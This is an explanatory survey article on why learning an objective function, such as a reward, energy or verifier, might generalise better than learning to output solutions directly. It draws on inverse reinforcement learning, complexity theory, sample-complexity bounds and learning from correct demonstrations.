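# Why learning an objective function can generalise better than learning to output solutions directly

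## The claim, its terms and the conditions it needs

An objective function scores every candidate solution to a problem, giving better solutions better scores. A navigation app, for instance, minimises travel time. People usually write such functions by hand, but a machine can also learn one from examples. A learning system can therefore either learn to output solutions directly or learn to score them and use a search procedure to look for one with a good score. An argument that goes back to the late 1990s favours learning to score. It holds that in many tasks the criteria for a good solution are simpler to state than a method for producing one, so a machine should learn the criteria from fewer examples and apply them more successfully to problems unlike those in its training.

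An *evaluator* is a learned function that takes a problem x and a candidate solution y and returns a score. A *generator* takes only x and outputs a y, without using a separate score. *Search* is any procedure that looks for an output the evaluator scores well, such as planning ahead, gradient descent, reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), or drawing many samples and keeping the best.

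Both kinds of function can learn from the same examples, pairs of a problem and a good solution. To train a generator G, one adjusts it until G(x) lies close to y. An evaluator takes more care, since the pairs contain no bad solutions to compare against. LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, set out the procedure for evaluators that give low numbers to good answers. They call the score an energy, E(x, y), and the answer to a problem is whichever y has the least of it:

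y* = argmin over y of E(x, y)

Training lowers the energy of the correct answer and raises the energy of incorrect ones, particularly the incorrect answer with the lowest energy. If training only lowers the energy of correct answers, a flexible network can reach a perfect loss by giving every answer zero energy, which leaves it unable to rank them.

Different fields have their own names for evaluators:

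| Name | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Reward function | Single states or actions; the agent tries to make the sum over time large |
| Value function | A state or action, by the total future reward to expect from it under a given policy |
| Energy function | An answer y to a problem x; low when they fit, high when they do not |
| Reward model | A language model's responses, after training on human or machine preferences |
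| Verifier | A solution, by whether it is correct |

In sequential decision problems, the generator is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy by supervised learning to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from the same recordings, usually to plan with it afterwards.

### Where the claim comes from

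Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, according to an introduction on the forum LessWrong. Andrew Ng and Russell gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The paper also contains the best-known statement of the claim, that the reward function rather than the policy is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable ..." (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018).

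Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this reasoning, which they credit to Russell. A slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, will probably make a learned policy unusable, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward function still applies. If the new environment has extra states, the learner may only need to extend the reward function to cover them, but it would have to discard the policy. This argument is conceptual, so it gives a reason to expect an advantage but doesn't establish how large that advantage is in practice.

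The claim has changed little since. Dai and Du (2026) repeat it in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, but add that learning a reward means solving a reinforcement learning problem at every training step. The learned reward transfers to new dynamics (the rules by which actions change the state). Learning the policy directly avoids the extra computation but ties the policy to the dynamics of the demonstrations.

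The 2006 tutorial is the natural counterpart for energy functions, though its authors mostly argue for flexibility, which is a different virtue. A robot in front of an obstacle can often go left or right equally well. An energy function can be low for both, whereas a generator that minimises squared error will average the two and steer straight ahead. LeCun and colleagues also show that ordinary regression is a special case of their framework, with the energy

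E(x, y) = ½ ‖G(x) − y‖²

The y that minimises this is G(x). So we can rewrite any generator as an evaluator without changing how well it generalises. If learning an evaluator helps, the benefit must come from what the evaluator contains or from what the search adds.

That second possibility makes almost every experiment on the subject harder to interpret. In his lecture notes *Energy-Based Models*, LeCun names two problems with feed-forward networks, which compute an output in a fixed number of layers. The right answer may take a more complex calculation than those layers perform, and one input may have several valid outputs. Either problem would let an evaluator with a search beat a generator, even if the evaluator were no simpler.

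### A goal in a grid

An agent on a 10 by 10 grid can move up, down, left or right and has to reach one particular square. Naming the goal means picking one square out of 100, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A policy is a table with one of four moves for each square. Each entry takes 2 bits, so an arbitrary table takes 200 bits.

Now suppose the goal is in the top right corner and a wall runs between the fifth and sixth columns, with a single gap in the bottom row. In the left half, the table sends the agent down to the bottom row and then right, through the gap. If we close that gap and open another in the top row, without moving the goal, 46 of the table's 100 entries become wrong: the 45 that point down and the one that points through the old gap. A table that sent the agent right first, then down along the wall, would have only 10 wrong entries. With either table, though, an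 agent that starts anywhere in the left half ends up pushing against the wall where the gap used to be.

A planner that has the goal and the new map avoids this problem. It can work outwards from the goal, marking each square with its distance, and then step from any square to a neighbour with a lower number. On this grid, the search examines at most 100 squares.

Comparing 6.6 bits with 200 overstates the advantage of learning the goal, however, because it leaves out the map and the planner, which the learner also needs. A learner that has both need not consider all 2²⁰⁰ tables. If the planner breaks ties in a fixed way, only about 100 policies follow a shortest route to some goal, one for each goal square. Choosing among them also takes 6.6 bits. The saving comes from assuming that the expert has a single goal, which restricts the policies the learner has to search.

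Reward functions are not inherently short either. An arbitrary reward table with 256 possible levels per square takes 800 bits, four times as many as the policy. Ng and Russell dealt with this by favouring simple rewards. As The Gradient explains, their method includes a penalty that pushes the reward towards zero in all but a few states. One of their test problems also rewards only a single state, so their rewards are short partly because of the task and partly because of the penalty.

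The example of the moved wall still holds despite these objections. The old goal is still right, but the old table sends the agent into the wall. One can repair the table by following its moves to the square where they all lead, taking that square as the goal, and planning again on the new map. But this recovers the goal first, which is a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning. Storing the label "policy for square 37" and recomputing the table whenever the map changes also amounts to storing the goal.

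### Rewards and values

Rewards and values are both evaluators, but in the grid only the reward stays the same when the gap in the wall moves. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the run ends when it arrives, and rewards are discounted by 0.9 per step, so a square d steps from the goal has a value of 0.9ᵈ under the best policy. When the gap is at the bottom, the top square of the fifth column, just left of the wall, is 23 steps from the goal and has a value of about 0.09. When the gap moves to the top, the same square is 5 steps from the goal and its value is 0.59. The move changes the values of 45 of the 100 squares and leaves the reward unchanged in all of them.

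An agent with a value function can choose its next step by moving to the neighbour with the highest value. This works because the values already contain the results of planning, so they become outdated when the map changes. Dai and Du make the same point about energies over actions. If one fits an energy directly to the choices of an optimal expert, the result is (up to sign and scale) the *advantage*, the value of an action minus the value of the state. This, they write, "already integrates the future through the dynamics". Such an evaluator depends on its old environment much as a policy does, so knowing that a system scores its options tells us little about transfer.

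### Four meanings of "generalise"

The weakest sense of generalising is handling new cases of the same kind, such as a starting square that no demonstration covered, on the same map. LeCun and colleagues cite a standard guarantee that the gap between training loss and test loss shrinks to zero as the training set grows, provided that training and test samples are interchangeable and the family of functions is not too rich. Regression is a special case of this framework, so the guarantee covers generators too. In this setting, an evaluator's advantage can only be a matter of degree, such as needing fewer examples.

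The other senses concern problems *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the training examples, and the guarantee lapses there.

A system may face larger or harder cases than those it was trained on, such as a 20 by 20 grid or a puzzle with more pieces. Evaluators may have an advantage when a problem consists of many small constraints. Dai and Du describe learning an energy for a single constraint, such as "the two ends of this edge have different colours", and adding up as many copies as the new problem requires.

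It may face changed surroundings, as when the wall moves. Ng and Russell's claim is chiefly about this.

A model may also face new combinations of familiar parts, such as a known goal together with a known rule about squares to avoid. Dai and Du calculate that if K conditions describe a solution and each takes one of M values, a single model of the whole must be trained on enough of the Mᴷ combinations, while separately learned energies need to cover only K × M cases. With six conditions of five values each, that is 15,625 combinations compared with 30 cases. The count assumes that the conditions are independent given the solution, which holds, for example, when the solution alone determines whether each condition is met.

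Generalising in one of these senses is weak evidence of generalising in the others. For example, a score that still works when summed over a larger puzzle may still depend on features of the setting that never changed in training.

### What has to be true for the claim to hold

The argument from simplicity to better generalisation needs four conditions, and each can fail while the rest hold.

1. **The right evaluator is simpler than the right generator.** Computer scientists have a large class of problems, known as NP, in which checking a solution is quick and no quick general way of finding one is known. The amount by which producing a correct solution is harder than recognising one is the *generation-verification gap*. Everyday tasks are less tidy. The Gradient points out that a hand-written reward for driving would need an exhaustive list of behaviours, with a weight on each. In a well-known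 helicopter project that Arora and Doshi describe, the learned reward covered 24 features of flight. That looks short next to a controller for complex manoeuvres, but the count leaves out whatever work went into choosing the features.

2. **The learner needs less data for simpler functions.** A short description helps only a learner that leans towards short descriptions. Ng and Russell's penalty supplies such a leaning explicitly; a large neural network may or may not have one. An evaluator also has more to get right in one respect, since it must score bad answers as well as good ones. And the data may fail to single it out: many rewards fit the same behaviour, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains a proof that, for a wide class of models of behaviour, this ambiguity rules out any guarantee of transfer to new dynamics.

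3. **A search can find good outputs at acceptable cost.** With six possible labels for an image, a program can try them all. With every possible sentence or image as a candidate it cannot, and LeCun and colleagues warn that approximate methods may miss the true minimum. Where actions have consequences, the search also needs a model of them. Ge, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, draws the reward function and the dynamics model as separate inputs to the planner. A perfect reward with last year's map sends the agent into the wall. Even with a good model, the planner pays for its search at every decision, while a policy acts in a single pass.

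4. **The evaluator stays accurate on the outputs the search visits.** To make a decision, an energy function only has to be lowest at the correct answer. But that means every wrong answer must score worse, including strange ones that no training example resembled, and a search for low energy will tend to turn up the exceptions. Dai and Du raise the same worry about combined energies: each part must be accurate in the region the combination favours, where there may be few training examples for any part. *Over-optimisation* is the name for searching so hard for a high learned score that true quality stops rising or falls. A stronger search makes the third condition easier to meet and this one harder.

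## When checking a solution takes less computation than producing one

The best support for the first condition, that the right evaluator is simpler than the right generator, comes from complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

You can quickly check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box, but filling in the grid can take many false starts. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses it as an example of a task that is much easier to verify than to solve. Computer scientists count a procedure as quick if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. Roughly, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, and P is the class that a program can solve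 in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

The standard example is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses about true-or-false variables. Each clause names three conditions, such as "a is true" or "d is false", and at least one of them must hold. The task is to find values that satisfy every clause. 3-SAT is *NP-complete*, meaning one can translate any other problem in NP into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for all of them.

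### An energy function for 3-SAT

Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, turn a 3-SAT formula into an energy function. The problem x lists K clauses, the answer y gives a value to each variable, and

E(x, y) = e₁(x, y) + e₂(x, y) + … + e_K(x, y)

where e_k is 0 if y satisfies clause k and 1 if it does not. The energy is therefore the number of broken clauses, and an energy of 0 marks a solution. Take three clauses on four variables:

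1. a or b or c
2. a or b or not-d
3. not-a or not-b or d

If only d is true, clauses 1 and 2 fail and the energy is 2. Making b true as well satisfies both. Clause 3 still holds because a is false, so the energy drops to 0. Each clause takes three look-ups, so checking an answer to a formula with 400 clauses takes 1,200 look-ups. Trying every possible answer takes 16 attempts for this formula and about 10³⁰ for one with 100 variables.

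Du and colleagues make two remarks about this energy, both of which assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis is unproved and stronger than P ≠ NP, and it implies that the hardest 3-SAT formulas take exponential time to solve. The first remark is that a program can evaluate the energy in polynomial time, while a function that outputs the solution directly takes exponential time in the worst case. A network that outputs the solution in a single pass would have to be exponentially large.

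Going from 20 variables to 40, with twice as many clauses, doubles the work of checking an answer but multiplies the number of possible answers by about a million. Transformers and graph networks do only polynomially more computation on larger inputs. That is enough to compute an energy that checks an answer, but not enough to solve every formula. A network that learned to output solutions on small formulas will therefore fail on some large ones, however well it was trained.

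### Where the saving lies

The evaluator still needs a search, and under the same hypothesis that search takes exponential time in the worst case. Du and colleagues concede that minimising the energy would in principle take about as much computation as solving the problem directly. They propose training with a short, inexact search and running a longer one at test time. But a search with polynomially many steps is a polynomial-time method, so it must also fail on some large formulas. The energy remains correct on those formulas even though the system can't solve them. This has some practical use, because if the search stops at an energy of 2, the answer is wrong and the program can try again, whereas a generator's output doesn't show whether it is wrong.

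The remarks are also about running time, which is different from simplicity. A complete 3-SAT solver can be a very short program that loops through the possible answers, runs the checker on each, and stops at the first one that satisfies every clause. So a generator that can loop for as long as it needs is hardly longer than the evaluator. Du and colleagues also accept that, with iteration, the two networks could have similar numbers of parameters, though they write that training through exponentially many iterations is unstable.

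The clauses themselves provide a better case for simplicity. Each clause depends on three conditions and fails in only one of their eight combinations. A learner that gets this eight-row table right can score a formula of any size by applying the table to each clause and adding the results. This would hold even if P equalled NP. The learner must also learn that the score is a sum over clauses, unless a designer builds that in. The tasks on which Du and colleagues tested their method, such as addition, matrix inversion and shortest paths, all have polynomial-time solvers, so the hardness of 3-SAT can't explain their results.

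This energy is also poorly suited to gradient descent, the search method they use. *Unsupervised Learning of Compositional Energy Concepts* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2021), which gives an earlier version of the argument, rounds each variable to the nearest whole number before checking the clauses. Moving b from 0.2 to 0.3 then changes nothing, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction. Smoothing the energy would provide a slope to follow. For instance, the score for clause 1 could be replaced with (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), which agrees with the original when every variable is 0 or 1. But the search could still get stuck where no small change lowers the energy.

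Typical formulas may also be easier to solve than the worst case. In the example above, 11 of the 16 answers are solutions, so a blind guess usually works. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, because those formulas have structure that a solver can exploit. A generator trained on them might learn to exploit it too. No one has shown that a solver must search. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a blog post on complexity theory, gives a deliberately silly example of a rule that computes the answer to a hard graph problem from the eigenvalues of the graph's matrix. The rule doesn't work, but a proof that P ≠ NP would have to exclude it along with every other fast method.

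A function can be easy to compute but hard to learn. Cryptographers design keyed functions that run in microseconds with the key but look random to anyone who sees only their inputs and outputs. An evaluator that depended on such a function would take little computation to run, but would be practically impossible to learn from examples.

### Problems where checking is no easier

Suppose a salesperson has to visit 20 cities and return home. Checking that a route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres takes a few additions. Confirming that it is the shortest means ruling out about 6 × 10¹⁶ others, and although clever methods can skip most of them, no known method runs in polynomial time. Verifying that a route is the best may therefore take about as much computation as finding it. A search can still find better routes without this verification, because route length is easy to compute and ranks any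 two routes, but these comparisons don't show when it has reached the shortest one.

One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, and whether checking a solution takes less computation than producing one depends on the task. If the task is to produce any input together with its output, producing the pair and checking it each take one run of the function. If the task is to find an input that gives a specified output, producing a solution is infeasible, but checking one still takes a single run. If the task is to produce an output that came from a prime number, checking is harder than producing unless the generator also supplies the prime. The generator only has to pick a prime and run the function, but a checker that receives only the output would have to find the prime.

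The reversal is more extreme in software. A program that returns the square of its input takes one line to write, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it returns the square of its input. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* explains that this follows from Rice's theorem.

The gap also disappears when computing the score requires producing a solution first. For example, computing the regression energy, ½ ‖G(x) − y‖², requires running the generator G. Evaluating a 3-SAT energy of this form would require solving the formula. Ordinary training doesn't prevent a network from learning such an energy, so one can't assume that a learned evaluator has learned a check that takes less computation than solving the problem.

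### The dispute over verification in general

Cases like these are central to a long argument on LessWrong. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the intuition that checking is easier than generating comes from a biased sample. People think of problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually halts. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

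One commenter replied that the difficulty comes from borderline cases. Making a pile of sand more than six inches tall is easy, while judging whether a 6.0000001-inch pile is tall enough is hard, but whoever receives that pile can ask for a taller one. Likewise, a client can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. Wentworth answered that the difficulty comes from adversaries instead, because a checker has to work on every input, including inputs chosen to fool it. He thinks reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error.

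The commenter countered that a security hole is hard to find but usually easy to confirm once pointed out. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, relies on the same observation in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he suggests having a second language model flag possible bugs for a human to judge. This helps confirm that a flaw exists, but another participant in the thread noted that confirming there are none is a different problem.

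Another objection was that P ≠ NP concerns problems where the solver may supply a proof. If one can choose the form of the proof, checking never has to be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the proof and run the solver itself.

Wentworth later argued in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that most of the things he buys have flaws he couldn't spot when he bought them. In the comments he added that choosing the best fridge is not in NP, since he can't write down a test of whether a fridge is best by his own long-term values. Critics answered that checking something can be hard and still be easier than making it. Hidden flaws in a fridge count against their view only if building a better fridge would be easier than noticing the flaws.

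Another critic thought he was using "problem" in two senses. Counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula is probably outside NP, but a slow, well-defined procedure can do it. Choosing a fridge has no such procedure, because nobody has written the function that scores fridges. With a fast scoring function, it would be easy to score every fridge and pick the best.

Complexity theory helps little here because it takes the criterion as given, while most of the difficulty with a learned objective is getting the criterion right. Wentworth's point about adversaries also applies, since a strong search has much the same effect as an adversary. Sending back doubtful answers helps only if the evaluator gives them low scores.

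### Rewards, dynamics, policies and values

For sequential problems, several researchers have compared how large a function must be to represent the reward, the dynamics, the optimal policy and the optimal value function.

In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) count the straight-line pieces in each function's graph. Their example has one state variable, a number between 0 and 1 written in binary. Each step removes the first digit after the point and shifts the others left. Action 1 also adds 2⁻ᴴ, where H is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. Apart from carries, this flips digit H of the new state. The reward is approximately the first digit, so the agent gets more reward when 1s reach the front. The best rule is to take action 1 whenever digit H + 1 of the current state is 0. With H = 4, the state 0.01100 calls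 for action 1. The shift gives 0.1100, and adding 0.0001 gives 0.1101.

For each action, the dynamics have at most three pieces and the reward has two. The optimal policy has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, which is 32 for H = 4 and about two million for H = 20. Even a policy that earns 92% of the best possible reward needs exponentially many pieces. Planning k steps ahead before using a value function reduces the number of pieces the value function needs by a factor of about 2ᵏ.

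Still, "take action 1 if digit H + 1 is 0" is a one-line rule. A program that can double a number H times can express it simply, but a shallow network can't. Dong and colleagues note that a model with H layers could represent the value function, but they found such models hard to train.

They also generated 1,000 random problems with a horizon of ten steps and at most four pieces in the dynamics. In 8.6% of them, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. With a generator designed to produce more fluctuation, 68.7% of the problems had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces. On one problem whose optimal policy had 765 pieces, a standard value-learning method fell short of the optimum even with 16,384 hidden units and a million episodes, but adding three steps of planning with learned dynamics brought it close. In realistic simulations, however, they found no optimal value function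 too complex for a large enough network to represent.

*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) uses a more standard measure: whether a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with fixed depth and polynomial size can compute a function. In its simplest example, the state is a string of bits, an action flips two of them, and the all-zeros string earns a reward. Checking for all zeros is easy. The agent can reach the reward from 1010 in one action but can never reach it from 1000, because flipping two bits doesn't change whether the number of 1s is even. The value function must therefore determine whether that number is even, which no such circuit can do.

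Zhu and colleagues prove a similar gap for a broader class of problems, but they don't rank policies. An easy optimal policy in the bit-flipping example is to flip the two leftmost 1s until none remain.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, use two constructions to rank the model, the optimal policy and the optimal value function by computational complexity. One turns 3-SAT into a game. The agent sees a formula and can either give up at once for a reward of 0.5 or set the variables one by one, earning 1 if they satisfy the formula and 0 if they don't. Shallow circuits can compute the rewards and transitions. But the right first move depends on whether the formula has a solution, so computing the optimal policy or the optimal value function is NP-complete.

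In the other construction, the agent evaluates a logic circuit by choosing one gate at a time, and earns a reward if the final output is 1. Choosing a gate whose inputs are already available is easy. Predicting the final output from the start is *P-complete*, which means it can be done in polynomial time but probably can't be sped up much by running steps in parallel. The policy is therefore as easy to compute as the reward and dynamics, while the value function is much harder.

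| Construction | Reward and dynamics | Optimal policy | Optimal value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting digits (Dong and colleagues) | At most three pieces per action | 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces | A fractal |
| Flipping bits (Zhu and colleagues) | Shallow circuit | Not ranked in the paper | No shallow circuit of polynomial size |
| 3-SAT game (Feng and Zhong) | Shallow circuit | NP-complete | NP-complete |
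| Circuit game (Feng and Zhong) | Shallow circuit | Shallow circuit | P-complete |

All four constructions have deterministic dynamics, and Dong and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the reward. Feng and Zhong extend their circuit results to neural networks with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, assuming widely believed but unproved separations between complexity classes. They also point out that such networks can represent every part of the broader class that Zhu and colleagues studied, so this gap disappears for neural networks.

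Both groups looked for the same ordering in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots. They trained an agent, then fitted small networks to the reward, the dynamics and the agent's value function. Zhu and colleagues found much larger errors for the value function than for the reward or dynamics in all five of their environments. Feng and Zhong also fitted the policy in four environments, and its error was smaller than the value function's but larger than the other two. This is moderate evidence at best, because people wrote these rewards as short formulas, so we should expect them to be simple. The networks also learned from correct reward labels, which someone inferring a reward from behaviour would not have.

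*Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (2025) gives a more favourable result for value functions, constructing networks that approximate them without exploding in size as the number of state variables grows. This doesn't contradict Dong and colleagues, whose example has a single state variable and becomes complex as the horizon lengthens.

The dynamics can also be the hardest part to represent. Dong and colleagues describe a state in which some variables behave in arbitrarily complicated ways but don't affect the reward. A robot that sorts parcels beside a busy road is in roughly this position, because a full model of its surroundings would have to predict the traffic, which its policy can ignore.

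## How many examples an evaluator needs compared with a generator

Learning theory can turn a difference in simplicity into a difference in training examples, at least when the learner chooses from a finite list of candidate functions. Theorists call this list a *hypothesis class*, H, and write |H| for its size. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes, consider a learner that picks any candidate that fits all of its training examples. They prove that it needs no more than

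m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples to have at most a probability δ of picking a candidate that errs on more than a fraction ε of new cases.

If a candidate is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases, the chance that it gets all m random examples right is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

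Suppose each example in the 10 by 10 grid with a single goal square is a random square and the expert's move there, and ε and δ are both 0.05. For the 100 possible goals, the bound is (4.61 + 3.00) / 0.05, or about 152 examples. For all 4¹⁰⁰ possible tables of moves, it is (138.63 + 3.00) / 0.05, or about 2,833 examples.

The ratio of 19 to 1 exaggerates the real difference, because the bound is only an upper limit. After 300 random examples, a learner that only memorises moves will have seen about 95 of the 100 squares, so 2,833 examples is far more than it needs. The bound also depends only on the number of candidates, so a generator restricted to the 100 policies that head for some goal has the same bound of 152 examples.

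An error rate of 5% per square can also hide a wrong goal. Suppose there is no wall and the planner always moves sideways before it moves up or down. Then the policies for two goals, one directly above the other, differ in only two squares, so a learner could be right about the other 98 and still head for the wrong goal.

### Why the bound says little about deep networks

The bound assumes that the class is finite, that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution, and that some candidate in the class is never wrong. Zhang (2019), in *CSC 665*, another set of lecture notes, gives a version without the last assumption, in which the learner aims to come within ε of the best candidate:

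m = 2 (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

For the grid, this raises the two figures to about 6,600 and 114,000.

Zhang points out that any network stored on a computer belongs to a finite class, because each weight uses a fixed number of bits. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, ln|H| is about 22 million, so the original bound at ε = 0.05 requires about 440 million examples, though networks often generalise from far fewer. The bound also gives an evaluator no advantage over a generator with the same number of weights. Similarly, a later theorem about language models shows no advantage when the reward and policy classes are equally rich.

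An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that the size of the class can't be the whole explanation. The researchers replaced the labels in an image dataset with random ones and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but their error on new images was 90%, the same as guessing among ten categories. Similar networks generalise well when the labels are real, so a bound that depends only on what the network could represent can't explain the difference.

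Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that an old refinement of the bound does much better. It gives each candidate h a weight P(h), chosen before seeing the data, with weights that sum to at most 1. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/P(h)), so a candidate with a high weight needs fewer examples even if the class is enormous. If candidates with shorter descriptions get higher weights, one can calculate the bound from a trained network's compressed file size. Wilson reports that such bounds give meaningful guarantees for models with billions of parameters.

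This is the closest learning theory comes to claiming that a simpler evaluator needs less data. But Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, caution that the classical theorems concern the size of a class, not the simplicity of its members. A small class of complicated functions gets the same guarantee as a small class of simple ones. The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. The same objection applies to Wilson's bound, which holds for any choice of weights, including one that favours complicated functions. Only a few candidates can have high weights, and the learner benefits if the right one is among them. An evaluator therefore needs fewer examples only if the learner's built-in preferences suit evaluators better than generators.

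### The evaluator that approves everything

In the grid calculation, each example gave the only correct move, so any candidate that disagreed with it was wrong. But many tasks have more than one correct answer: a maths problem may have millions of valid written solutions, and a demonstration gives one of them without showing which other answers are wrong. An evaluator that approves every answer fits any set of correct demonstrations perfectly, and so does an energy function that is zero everywhere. More demonstrations can't rule out either function, because both also fit every new correct answer.

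*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn from such data anyway. In the simplest version of the problem, an unknown reward function r(x, y) is 1 if y is a correct answer to question x and 0 otherwise. The learner sees m questions, each with one answer from a demonstrator, but no rewards. It must answer new questions nearly as well as the demonstrator, but its answers can differ.

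They compare two assumptions that could make this possible:

- **Reward class:** the true reward belongs to a known finite class R, and the demonstrator may choose answers in any way.
- **Demonstrator class:** the demonstrator's policy, including how often it gives each answer, belongs to a known finite class Π, and the reward may be anything.

If the demonstrator is always correct, assuming a small reward class is strictly weaker than assuming a small demonstrator class. Replacing each policy in a demonstrator class with a reward that accepts exactly the answers the policy might give produces a reward class that is no larger. The true demonstrator gives only correct answers, so a learner that scores well on the reward built from it also scores well on the true reward. Any guarantee for small reward classes therefore also applies to small demonstrator classes.

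A reward doesn't determine the demonstrator's policy. Suppose a reward accepts three answers to each of ten questions. For each question, a demonstrator could use any non-empty subset of the three, which gives seven options. If it uses its chosen answers equally often, there are 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, possible policies. If the frequencies can vary, there are infinitely many. To model the demonstrator, a learner has to learn which correct answers it uses and how often, even though neither affects correctness.

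### Where maximum likelihood fails

The usual way to train a generator on demonstrations is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the policy that gives the demonstrated answers the highest probability. Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood works well when the demonstrator class is small, but give a counterexample where the reward class is small and it fails. The counterexample has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Its two candidate rewards are r₀, which accepts only 0, and r₀₁, which accepts both.

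Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and 100 demonstrations, and r₀ is correct, so every demonstration is a 0. One policy answers 0 to every question in the training set and 1 to every other question. It gives the demonstrations a probability of 1, and it is a legitimate policy under r₀₁, which the data can't rule out. But it is right on at most 1% of the questions.

A policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood, so this example shows only that maximum likelihood *may* fail, and a different tie-breaking rule would prevent the failure. In another example, the policy with the highest likelihood is unique and still does badly. There is one question, and the learner may consider only policies that choose uniformly at random among all the answers a reward accepts. The wrong reward accepts y* and nine other answers, while the true reward accepts y* and ten answers that the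 wrong one rejects. The demonstrator always gives y*. The policy for the wrong reward gives y* with probability 1/10, compared with 1/11 for the right one, so maximum likelihood chooses the wrong reward however many demonstrations there are, and the resulting policy is correct 10% of the time. This failure depends on a poor choice of policies, since always answering y* would be correct every time.

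### A learner that takes a weighted vote

Joshi and colleagues' own learner gives every candidate reward a weight of 1 and then goes through the demonstrations one at a time.

1. It reads the question and adds up, for each possible answer, the weights of the rewards that accept it.
2. It chooses the answer with the largest total.
3. It looks at the demonstrated answer and sets the weight of every reward that rejects it to 0.
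4. It doubles the weight of every reward that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own.
5. It leaves the other weights alone.

A reward that approves every answer doesn't change which answer scores highest here, because it adds the same amount to every answer's total. With r₀ and r₀₁, the answer 0 gets two votes and the answer 1 gets one, so the learner answers 0 even to questions it has never seen.

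To see what the doubling does, take four candidates, of which A is correct, and a question with possible answers p and q:

| Reward | Accepts | Weight before | Weight after the demonstration p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | p | 1 | 2 |
| B | p and q | 1 | 1 |
| C | q | 1 | 0 |
| D | q | 1 | 0 |

The learner wrongly chooses q by three votes to two. It then sees p, eliminates C and D, and doubles A's vote. If A and B disagree about the next question, A wins by two votes to one. Without the doubling, they would tie.

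The total weight never rises. The learner chose the answer with the most support, so the rewards that accept only its answer weigh at least as much as those that accept only the demonstrated one. The learner removes the first group and doubles the weight of the second, so it takes away at least as much weight as it adds. The true reward never loses weight and doubles with every mistake, so after M mistakes it weighs 2ᴹ. This can't exceed the starting total of |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. With 100 candidate rewards, the learner makes at most six mistakes. A plain majority vote among the rewards that fit the data can make at least 49 mistakes on some classes of 100 rewards.

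To turn this into a policy for new questions, the learner goes through the m training examples once and saves the weights it used at each step. For each new question, it picks one of the m saved sets of weights at random and uses the resulting answer. When the demonstrations are all correct, the expected shortfall is of order log|R|/m, so reaching an error rate of ε takes on the order of log|R|/ε examples, regardless of how many answers are possible or how many are correct.

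This has the same form as the finite-class bound, with rewards in place of labelled functions, but the constants are worse. With 100 rewards and ε = δ = 0.05, the published guarantee requires well over 2,000 examples, compared with 152 for the grid. The theorem does establish that the number of examples required grows slowly with the size of the reward class.

### The earlier method

The idea of combining many possible rewards goes back to *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007), which studies sequential problems where the reward is a weighted sum of k known features and only the weights are unknown. The method treats learning as a game between an apprentice, who chooses a policy, and an opponent, who chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst compared with the expert. In each round, the algorithm plans the best policy for the current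 weights, compares its feature totals with the expert's, and shifts weight towards the features on which the apprentice does relatively badly. The final policy is a random choice among the policies from all rounds.

The number of rounds and the number of demonstrations both grow only with the logarithm of k. If the designer knows which features are desirable, the apprentice can also outperform the expert, which is not the aim of copying alone. But the main version of the method requires known environment dynamics, because it involves planning in every round.

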